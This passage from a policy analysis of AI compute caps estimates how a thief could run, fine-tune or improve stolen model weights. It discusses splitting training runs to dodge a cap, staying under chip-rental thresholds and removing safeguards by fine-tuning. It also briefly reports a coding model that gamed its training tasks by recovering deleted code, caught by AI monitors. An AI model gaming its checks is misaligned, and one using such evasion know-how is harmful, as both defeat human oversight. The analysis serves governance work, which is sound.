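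Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in the other skill, finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 major organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and a sudden rise in spending might have produced many of the same discoveries with older models. The security company AISLE found that even some small models that anyone can download could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in this kind of work were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter.

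A thief in April 2026 would therefore have gained several months' lead in exploit development and a less certain advantage in finding flaws. That lead would shrink as other developers caught up, but a few months could be enough for an intelligence service with particular targets in mind. The thief would also have avoided some of Anthropic's controls. A developer that runs its own model can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, but it can't do either with a copy running on someone else's chips.

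Searching a large amount of software takes much more inference than a single attack. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, $100 million buys 5 trillion tokens. Generating them with the example model would take about 1,900 H100s a month, which is easy for a large state and very hard for a criminal group with 16 H100s.

### How many copies could the United States and China run?

Estimates of China's computing power differ mainly because they count different chips. At the low end, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips totaled about 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's compute.

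ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April 2026 that 2.8 million H100-equivalents were available to China, including rented chips. That is about an eighth of the world total, and the 90% range is 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk article reached almost the same number by starting from the work that Chinese models do, though its author admits to a good deal of guessing. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, more recently estimated 4.6 million, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian news report.

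According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, customs and production records suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one. 80,000 Hours gives the American lead as 16 to one. ServerNews reports the same 16-to-one ratio from the Institute for Progress, but for training compute only, so seven to one is the better guide for running a stolen model.

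Even that may understate China's capacity to run models. An H100-equivalent measures arithmetic, but a chip generating text spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with little arithmetic power and very fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. If each H20 is as good as an H100 for running models, ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents rises to about 4.1 million.

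Suppose each copy of the example model works on its own task and writes 50 tokens a second, several times faster than a person reads. One chip supports 20 copies, as long as it belongs to a group large enough to hold the weights. If China set aside 1% of the 2.8 million chips in ChinaTalk's figure for a stolen model, it could run 560,000 copies at once. Using all of them would support 56 million copies, but China would have to shut down its existing services and research. With seven times the compute, the United States could run seven times as many copies.

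Ord's argument changes these numbers a lot. If every task took 100 times as much inference, the 560,000 copies would do only as much work as 5,600 do now. That might be too little to transform a national economy, but it would be plenty for a hacking unit or a research laboratory.

Washington's most recent attempt to restrict China's chip supply targets rented chips. Under a rule the US Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026, anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if the data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes the rule in detail. ChinaTalk estimates that renting provides about a fifth of China's compute, so the rule could noticeably reduce the size of any mass service if the department enforces it. But 760 chips can hold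 the example model 47 times over and run about 15,000 copies of it. A thief with a short list of valuable tasks could therefore stay under the threshold, though putting stolen weights in a foreign data centre would risk discovery.

### What a limit on chips or inference would reduce

Mass uses of a model shrink in proportion to the chips available. A country with half as many chips can serve half as many people or read half as many documents, and no limit on training has that effect. If Ord is right about where AI's abilities will come from, chip limits will also become more powerful over time, because each task will need more chips. China is exposed to such limits because it makes few chips of its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Enforcement can also work. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese imports of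 servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after Malaysia began to require export permits for AI chips.

Large searches for software flaws fall between the two extremes. The month-long search described above would take about ten years on 16 H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow outside declared sites, so a thief would have to choose a few targets.

Work on those few targets is the hardest use to prevent. Sixteen H100s can hold the example model and repeat AISI's ten attempts in less than a day. A stricter chip limit would not help much, because the weights would fit on seven H100s if stored at 4 bits each, usually with some loss of quality. A limit low enough to prevent this work would have to cover equipment that universities and small companies own in large numbers. The alternative is to control which models the chips may run, but inspectors can do that only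 on chips they know about.

Inference is also easier to spread out than training. Ord points out that it does not need one enormous data centre, so governments would find it harder to monitor by watching the largest sites, and export controls and checks on cloud customers would probably become less effective too. Many groups of 16 chips in different cities could together run many copies. Scher and colleagues' draft would count chips that work on the same task as one group, but separate copies can work on separate tasks.

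A training cap on its own might give a thief more chips to run the model on. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and inference in 2025. A company or state with a similar split that had to stop its large training runs could use those chips for inference instead, including to run a stolen model.

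## Adapting a stolen model: how much fine-tuning fits under a cap

A thief who wants to change a stolen model's behaviour or abilities has to train it further, so a training limit could apply. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, for example, caps later training of an existing model at 10²³ FLOP and requires approval for any run above 10²² FLOP. Whether an adaptation fits under these thresholds depends mainly on whether the thief wants different behaviour or more ability.

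### Four kinds of later training

Supervised fine-tuning uses examples of requests paired with good answers. The model learns to predict each answer token by token, as in pretraining but on far less data. This mostly changes how the model behaves, such as its tone, the format of its answers and which requests it accepts. Each token costs 6 FLOP per active parameter, the same as in pretraining. For the example model and 1 billion tokens, about 11,000 short novels, the total is:

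6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The original training took 30,000 times as much compute as the fine-tuning. Sixteen H100s could do the arithmetic for the fine-tuning in about five hours. A cap of 10²³ operations would allow fine-tuning on about 330 billion tokens, or 1% of the number the developer used in the original training.

Low-rank fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. A layer's weights form a grid, and the method represents the change to that grid as the product of two much thinner grids. An 8,192 by 8,192 grid has 67 million weights, while two grids that are each 8,192 long and 16 wide have 262,144 in total, or 0.4% as many.

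Compute falls much less than that, because every token still passes through the whole model and the error signal travels back through it. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) therefore counts compute for both the frozen and the new weights. The method skips only the calculation of how to adjust each original weight, which takes about 2 of the 6 FLOP. That brings the example down to 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

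Low-rank fine-tuning reduces memory use more than it reduces compute, and memory may be the tighter limit on 16 H100s. Ordinary training stores several extra numbers for every weight it adjusts, but low-rank fine-tuning stores them only for the small grids it trains. It therefore does more to get around a limit on chips than a limit on FLOP.

Continued pretraining trains the model on a large amount of new text to teach it knowledge it lacks. The formula in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) is again 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Total compute is higher than for fine-tuning because developers use far more tokens.

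Reinforcement learning also takes compute to generate and score attempts at a task. The model generates the attempts itself, and a program or another model scores them. Generating an attempt takes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, and learning from it takes about 6. Some developers use another 2 to compare the model with an older copy, to stop it from drifting too far. One billion tokens of attempts would therefore take the example model 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 5 × 10²⁰ with the comparison, plus the scoring. Scoring with a program that checks a sum adds almost nothing, but scoring with a second model can add a noticeable amount.

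Reinforcement learning also takes longer than you would expect from its FLOP total. Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that reinforcement learning runs at 5–20% of a chip's top speed, compared with 15–35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

A cap has to specify whether it covers generating the attempts, because that is inference and changes no weights. If inspectors counted only the updates, they would miss at least a quarter of the compute above, and a larger share for a developer that discards many attempts without training on them.

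### Changing behaviour costs far less than adding ability

A few years ago, almost all fine-tuning would have fitted under such a cap. It typically took less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01%, according to a 2023 paper by Davidson and colleagues cited in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). For the example model, 1% is 9 × 10²² FLOP, just under the cap.

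Pistillo and Villalobos also looked for the point at which later training adds new general abilities. They used a published formula for how a language model's prediction error falls as its training compute grows. A 2% improvement is large enough to distinguish from chance, and by the formula it takes 14.4% more compute. They rounded this up to 15% and proposed that regulators ignore any fine-tuning below that threshold. For the example model, the threshold would be 1.35 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

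The formula describes pretraining, so it is a poor guide to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's improvement from GPT-4o to o1 suggests this, since it was large and probably took little compute. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI also used GPT-4o as the base model for o3 and the GPT-5 series, and for 18 months all of its gains came from post-training.

A project at the information company Thomson Reuters shows how much compute both kinds of change took on one model. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, started with Qwen3.5-397B, a publicly downloadable Chinese model with 17 billion active parameters. They first changed its values, including how it handles political questions. This took 5.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 210 hours on a single Nvidia B200 chip. The model's score for political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 85.3, while its average score across 24 test categories barely moved, from 73.0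 to 73.6.

They then trained the model for legal, tax and journalistic work, which took 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, 900 times as much. Continued pretraining used just over half of this compute, and reinforcement learning used most of the rest. The average rose to 78.5, one point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the comparison. The score on a test of long legal assignments rose from 70.6 to 85.7.

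The average overstates the gain in ability, because about a third of the rise from 73.0 to 78.5 came from political neutrality. Some of the tests were also the company's own, and the model's coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. Changing the model's values would use only about 0.5% of the 10²³ cap, while the full adaptation would use more than four times the cap. The continued pretraining alone would exceed the cap, and so would the second of the two reinforcement-learning stages.

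Cursor, which makes software for programmers, went much further. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model built from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, another model with published weights. Continued pretraining and reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 36.0 to 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark and from 47.3 to 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a public one. Composer 2 scored 73.7 on a third benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, but the gain there is less certain because Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 in Cursor's tests and 73.0 in Moonshot's.

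The next version, Composer 2.5, started from the same Kimi weights and reached 69.3 on Terminal-Bench. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the improvement to more training, more complex tasks and new methods. Cursor used 25 times as many artificially generated tasks as before. According to its *Composer* page, 85% of the model's compute went into the training that Cursor added.

Cursor gives no total in FLOP, but Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* report allows a minimum estimate. K2, the model that preceded K2.5, had 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula. If K2.5's compute includes at least that much and makes up 15% of the total, then Cursor added at least 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 170 times the cap and nearly twice the compute used to train the example model. The estimate assumes that Cursor counted both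 shares in the same way.

A post-training cap would therefore have ruled out Composer 2.5, and it would also stop a thief from improving a stolen model on that scale. But the thief would still benefit from the owner's reinforcement learning, unless they copied the model before that stage and had to repeat the compute-heavy training themselves.

The quality of an adaptation also depends on more than compute. In *RSI Arena* (2026), AI agents post-trained models with up to 1,000 hours of chip time each. People preferred the model trained by Gemini 3.8 Flash, which used 19 hours, to two models whose agents used about 1,000. On H100s at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 hours would be roughly 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, below the reporting threshold. A thief with good data and skilled staff could get more out of the permitted compute than these totals suggest.

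### Can inference replace the missing reinforcement learning?

What a thief loses under a post-training cap depends partly on what reinforcement learning does to a model. On one view, reinforcement learning mainly makes the model more likely to give good answers it could already find. A thief could then get many of the same answers without training, by running the model repeatedly and keeping the attempts that pass a check. On the other view, it teaches the model things that repeated attempts without the training would almost never produce.

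In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning in chess, where a program can check every move. They trained small models on records of human games, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, this reinforced correct moves that the models already tended to play. On hard puzzles, it sometimes led them to play correct moves they had almost never played before, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

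With more training, the models got steadily better at solving a chess puzzle on the first try. But when they were allowed 16 tries, more training hardly improved the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse. This suggests that a thief could make up for much of the missing training with extra attempts, at least where checking an answer is easy. However, Cursor found that its programming model, Composer 2, improved both on average and in the best of several attempts. Composer 2 is far larger than the chess models, and programming is closer to what a thief would want from a stolen model, so the chess results probably understate what the cap would take away.

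Ord estimates that reinforcement learning compute must increase about 10,000-fold to match the improvement from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. Epoch AI replies that this estimate rests on little data. If Ord is roughly right, a thief with a few valuable tasks would do better to use more inference than to break a training cap, though this would not hold for a mass service.

Shen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning works better on a better-pretrained model. Models pretrained on more games scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning and improved faster as it continued. A language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. The largest model in either test had only 1 billion parameters. If the pattern holds at larger sizes, 10²³ FLOP of training is more useful to someone with stolen frontier weights than to someone with a weaker public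 model.

The best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning also rose as budgets grew, from 5% to 32% for a chess model with 20 million parameters. If the same happens with frontier models, a fixed post-training cap will forbid a growing part of what developers do to improve their models.

### Enlarging the model

A thief who wants a larger model than the stolen one could copy the stolen weights into part of a bigger network and train the result. The bigger network learns faster because part of it already works. Pistillo and Villalobos collected estimates that this saves 20–76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch.

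The top of that range comes from an image model. The same technique saved 39% and 60% on two language models, and other techniques saved about 20% to 50%. All of these language models were tiny by current standards, so the saving on a trillion-parameter model could be quite different.

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters, twice as many as the example model, from scratch on 30 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Enlarging the stolen model instead would reduce this to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it saved 20% of the compute, or to 4.3 × 10²⁴ if it saved 76%. Even the lowest figure is 43 times the draft's post-training cap and more than four times its 10²⁴ FLOP cap on new models.

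The table below applies the published figures to the example model. For the Thomson and Cursor projects, compute rises in proportion to active parameters, assuming that a model with more of them would need the same number of tokens.

| Change to the example model | New compute | Under the draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Allowed without a report |
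| Change of values, as by Chen and colleagues | 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | Allowed without a report |
| Fine-tuning on 30 billion tokens | 9 × 10²¹ FLOP | Allowed without a report |
| Fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens | 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval; at the cap |
| Full professional adaptation, as by Chen and colleagues | 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Doubling the active parameters | 4.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Forbidden |
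| Coding specialisation, as by Cursor for Composer 2.5 | At least 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Forbidden |

Lowering the cap would do little to prevent the fine-tuning in the first three rows. The cap would have to fall by a factor of more than 300 to forbid fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens, and inspectors would then have to watch a great many small, ordinary projects. Pistillo and Villalobos note that one public website listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024.

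A thief could get around the cap on the forbidden rows by splitting the work into smaller runs, because the draft has no explicit rule for adding runs together. The professional adaptation, for example, could be divided into 14 runs of 10²³ FLOP, each continuing from the last. Pistillo and Villalobos would count the total fine-tuning compute across all runs, and a post-training cap needs the same provision.

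### Weights that resist harmful fine-tuning

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards with little compute. Some researchers are therefore trying to build models that resist harmful fine-tuning. They work mainly on models with published weights, but a stolen copy would carry the same protection.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Resistance to fine-tuning can only increase the compute required. That alone may not stop a well-funded attacker, but a compute cap limits how much a thief subject to it can use. If a harmful change normally took 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a 35-fold increase would push it over the reporting threshold, and about a 335-fold increase would push it over the cap.

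No current method can guarantee increases like these. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing techniques lack a theoretical basis and fail under systematic testing. The paper's own method provably slows ordinary fine-tuning, but the paper also proves that an attacker who understands the method can restore normal speed with modest overhead, and that a broad class of similar methods has the same weakness. Such protection may prevent accidental misuse, but it would probably not stop an intelligence service.

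Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising. If a model never learned a subject, fine-tuning has no knowledge to bring back, so the thief has to teach it. Adding that ability could take much more compute than changing the model's behaviour, enough for a cap to restrict it. In one project that Casper and colleagues describe, filtering the data took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

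Filtering has worked best for whole fields of science, such as weapons-related biology. It has done less to stop general behaviors, such as toxic language, or to remove narrower scientific topics. One attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss model was ineffective. Nobody yet knows how well filtering would work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

Filtering can also make a model less useful to the trusted customers of a company that keeps its weights private. Mythos Preview, for example, would have been much less useful to Anthropic's Glasswing partners without its knowledge of software flaws. A developer may therefore be least willing to filter out the abilities it most wants to sell to these customers, even though a thief would most want them too.

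### Testing an adapted model

After adapting a stolen model, the thief needs to test whether the change worked and what else it affected. Chen and colleagues point out that these tests need to show what changed from the starting version, unlike tests of a model trained from scratch. The tests have to cover abilities that nobody meant to alter, since training on one subject can make a model forget another. For example, the coding score of Chen and colleagues' model fell.

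The thief can do all of this by running the two versions on the same tasks. Suppose each version gets 5,000 tasks and is allowed 100,000 tokens per task, for a total of 1 billion tokens across both. For the example model, that takes 10²⁰ FLOP, a third of the compute for the smallest fine-tuning job in the table. None of it counts towards a training cap, because testing doesn't change the weights.

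Cursor does something similar on a larger scale. To test a version of Composer 2 during training, Cursor copied it to chips set up for inference and ran it in the software that customers use. If a thief tested 20 versions of the example model this way, on 5,000 tasks each, the tests would use 10²¹ FLOP. This is 1% of the 10²³ cap, and again it would not count toward the cap.

A model can learn to pass a test without doing the job, so checks beyond test scores are needed. During its training, Composer 2.5 sometimes recovered deleted code from leftover files instead of writing it. Cursor found these cases with AI tools that monitored the model's actions. Chen and colleagues also had practising lawyers compare answers. Such checks require more inference and skilled people, but no large training run.

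Finding a good recipe for the adaptation is a separate task that does require training. Chen and colleagues estimate that the chips for their final run cost less than $450,000, while the whole project cost about $40 million. Most of that paid for research, engineering and experiments that the company can reuse. A thief without a working recipe would have to do some of this work, but many of the experiments can use small models or short runs that fall below the reporting threshold.

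Small runs can also help predict large ones. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes ScaleRL, a method that fits a curve to the results of smaller reinforcement-learning experiments and extends it to more compute. A thief could use such a curve to judge whether a longer run would be worthwhile. But Shen and colleagues note that improvement levels off only after very long training, and that shorter runs do not reliably show at what level. A thief who stays under the cap can therefore measure how fast a stolen model is improving, but may not learn how good it could become.

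## Stolen training methods: when a recipe needs a large run to pay off

A thief with stolen weights but no recipe for improving them has to find one by experiment, and Chen and colleagues' project shows that this search can cost far more than the final run. Stolen training methods shorten the search, but they don't produce a model until someone completes a training run with them, and a training cap limits that run.

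### What a recipe saves

A stolen method spares the thief the work of discovery (having the idea and trying it on small models) and many of the validation runs that follow. The thief still has to carry out the application run, which turns the method into a finished model.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives a sense of how large the savings could be. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and only 9.6% of it went to the final runs of models it released. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies whose stock-market filings gave the totals. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models.

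If the example model's developer divided its spending as OpenAI did, a thief with all of the developer's methods might get the same model for slightly less than a tenth of the money. The real saving would be smaller because some of the developer's research is for later models, and the thief would need to run tests to make the recipe work on different chips and data.

MiniMax and Z.ai can already learn from published papers, rumours and researchers who change jobs, yet they still spend far more on experiments than on final runs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites this as a reason to doubt that copying ideas could make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute. Even a company that understood a new method perfectly would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Theft probably saves more than imitation, because a spy could also learn the code, the exact settings and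 the list of ideas that failed.

Under Scher and colleagues' main cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the thief could not apply a stolen recipe at the size of the example model. The thief would still save on discovery, since small experiments would stay lawful. The owner's validation results would become harder to replace, because nobody bound by the cap could lawfully repeat a test that the owner ran at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the cap took effect. A rival might be able to get the result only by stealing it.

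A method's value also depends on how easily it carries over to other models and hardware, and on how long it gives an advantage before others find it or something better replaces it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these transferability and shelf life. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, so a spy who had stolen that method would have gained only a short lead. A thief who lacks the chips to use a method can sell it to someone who has them.

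Training methods are hard to guard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worked with 20 experts and identified 44 ways to steal such methods. The experts thought that even the least capable attackers could learn methods from people, for instance employees who talk too freely at conferences or social events. Some of the most important ideas are short enough to leak in one overheard phone call, unlike a terabyte of weights.

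### Inventing a method often takes little compute

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much a cap on compute would hinder discovery. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Scher and colleagues. The study lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, two models with published weights. The innovations include network designs, ways of splitting text into tokens, and techniques for dividing a run across many chips.

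For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the speed of the hardware. All the experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. The example model's training run takes 225,000 times as much compute.

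Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount of compute to develop. Many of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so a brief test is enough to check them. Developing them can still require many chips at once. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training across chips, was developed on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations could have been developed under various caps. A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have allowed about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. GPT-2 took roughly 1 to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, based on figures in Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. That is well below the 10²² FLOP at which Scher and colleagues' draft requires a report, and eight H100s is half of what the draft lets people keep outside declared sites.

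These counts leave out failed experiments and much of the later validation at large scale, so the developers used more compute than the counts show. But researchers working under a cap would be more careful with compute, and might have managed with less than the experiments in the papers used. The study covers only pretraining methods found in open models, and secret methods at the largest companies could have taken much more compute to develop.

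The published experiments behind a single method use very little compute compared with a frontier training run, but Denain and Wu found that most research compute doesn't go to final training runs. Companies spend much of it testing many ideas, most of which they may never use. A thief therefore probably saves more compute by learning which methods the owner kept and which it dropped than by learning any one method.

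Discovering new methods is also taking more compute. Among innovations that took a significant amount, the total compute used rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, Barnett expects the median to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. A cap near that level would begin to hinder discovery as well as application, and stolen methods would spare a capped developer research that it could not easily do itself.

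### Most of the gain has come at large scale

A method that takes few resources to invent may still need a large training run to be worth much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures how a method's benefit changes with the size of the run, using a metric called compute-equivalent gain. A method has a gain of 10× if it reaches a given level of performance with a tenth of the compute that an older method needs.

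Researchers trained small language models, removed or replaced one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements individually saved less than a factor of 2 in compute. Their gains also overlapped: multiplying them predicted a total gain of 21.7× over the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, but combining the improvements gave only 7.9×. A thief who steals several training methods should therefore expect a smaller total gain than the product of their separate gains.

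Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Chinchilla scaling, published in 2022, also matters more in larger runs. It corrected a 2020 rule from researchers at OpenAI for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. The earlier rule had favoured larger models too heavily.

Extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about the size of notable training runs in 2023, the results imply a total gain of 3,360× over the LSTM:

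352 (Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla scaling) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The two changes whose benefits grow with scale account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, the usual way to divide up factors that multiply. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20×. The same methods therefore produce a gain about 170 times as large in the larger run.

These large-scale figures are extrapolations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the trend has to hold across a more than 100,000-fold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues also leave out post-training and say little about improvements in data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain most of the progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests an error in the other direction. The study assumes a constant 2× gain from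 building a network out of many specialised parts, as in the example model. Two other studies put that gain at 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰, and both found that it grows with compute.

The "large-scale" runs in this research are small compared with the proposed caps. A run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is little more than a hundredth of Scher and colleagues' main cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a thief who stayed under that cap would still get the full gain the study measured. The thief would lose only the part of a gain that appears above 10²⁴ FLOP.

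Between 10¹⁶ and 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the total gain grew about as fast as compute raised to the power 0.36. If a stolen set of methods followed the same pattern, cutting the run from 9 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁴ FLOP would reduce the gain by a factor of 9^0.36, or about 2.2, and cutting it to 10²² FLOP would reduce the gain about twelvefold. Nobody knows whether today's secret methods follow this pattern, but this rough calculation suggests that the main cap would weaken them and that a much lower cap could make many of them useless.

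The gain from stealing a training method also depends on what the thief already knows. Every serious developer uses the Transformer, so a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. Only unpublished methods offer a gain, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that leading companies may be able to stop some of theirs from spreading, which would slow smaller developers' efforts to catch up.

### Do the two findings conflict?

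Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in training methods dramatically, while Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute might slow it substantially. They differ largely because Barnett estimated the compute needed to invent a method, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated the benefit of using it. The Transformer fits both accounts, since its inventors needed only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP but most of its benefit came later, in much larger runs.

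Barnett also weights every innovation equally. Allowing half of them could preserve far more or far less than half of the total gain, depending on whether that half includes the few that matter most.

Researchers still disagree about whether discovering such methods takes large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues argue that a method whose benefit grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small test, or even do harm, so researchers without large runs could overlook it. Conversely, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Barnett's count of published experiments includes little of the testing needed to tell which methods work at scale. A thief skips that testing by stealing the results, so a cap on training compute could make the owner's test results more valuable even as it makes the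 full recipe harder to use.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer a simple model of an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the available methods and T is training compute, measured in comparable units. While A is smaller than T, doubling A doubles capability. Once A exceeds T, better methods add nothing until training compute increases. For a thief under a low compute cap, a frontier recipe could be full of ideas that only help in training runs larger than the cap allows.

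They add that developers may have found so many methods for large runs because they kept doing large runs. Under a lasting limit, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university labs already do. Barnett expects a similar shift. A cap would then reduce the value of existing frontier recipes at first. Over several years, though, people would develop new recipes that suit the cap, and those would be worth stealing.

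### How a cap can make stolen methods more valuable

If a method makes training m times as efficient, a run capped at C FLOP performs like a run of m × C FLOP with the old methods. Epoch AI calls this product effective compute. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and m = 9, a thief could stay within the cap and train a model as good as the example model, which took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Without a cap, a thief with plenty of chips could get the same improvement by using nine times as much compute, so stealing the method would only save money and time. Under the cap, the extra compute is unlawful, so better methods are the main way left to pretrain a better model. The cap may therefore increase what a capped developer would pay for a stolen method, even though it lowers the best result the method can achieve.

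The size of m depends on how far ahead the victim is and how fast methods improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of 2.8 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this estimate with two later figures, equivalent to halving every 6 and 7½ months.

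Some newer estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's best guess for all training, including post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the least compute anyone had used to reach each level of ability, using models from 2023 to 2025, and found that this minimum fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

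Gundlach found a much lower rate of improvement in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. Contestants must reach a set level of error on fixed data. Comparing their records with GPT-2 gives a gain of about 1.6× a year from 2019 to 2026. This agrees with Gundlach and colleagues' result for runs of around 10¹⁸ FLOP, so it is a better guide to a very tight compute cap than to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

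The table below applies each rate to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming that the thief would otherwise have used the same methods as the example model's developer and that the gain does not depend on scale.

| Estimate | Gain per year | A capped run with methods six months newer performs like | Lead needed to match the example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, fixed data (Gundlach) | 1.6× | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 56 months |
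| Halving every eight months (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues) | 2.8× | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 25 months |
| All training, best guess (Epoch AI) | 10× | 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 11 months |
| Catching up, 2023–2025 (MIRI) | 16–60× | 4.0–7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6–10 months |

The highest rates probably overstate what stolen methods alone could do. A developer who is catching up can train on the outputs of earlier, stronger models. Epoch AI notes that this makes training look more efficient, because the count leaves out the compute used to train those models. If better data explains much of the progress, a thief would need the data, or the recipe for making it, as well as the code.

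The value of stolen methods also depends on whether their gain shrinks in smaller runs. Suppose the methods give m = 10 in a run the size of the example model's. If the gain is the same at every size, a run at the cap performs like a 10²⁵ FLOP run and slightly outperforms the example model. If the gain shrinks by the factor of 2.2 worked out above, the capped run performs like a 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP run, which is half the example model's compute. That is still over four times the effective compute the thief could have reached without the theft.

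### Methods that work on existing weights

Using a pretraining method requires training a new model, or at least a long additional training run. Methods for post-training and for running a finished model work on existing weights, and a training limit affects the two differently.

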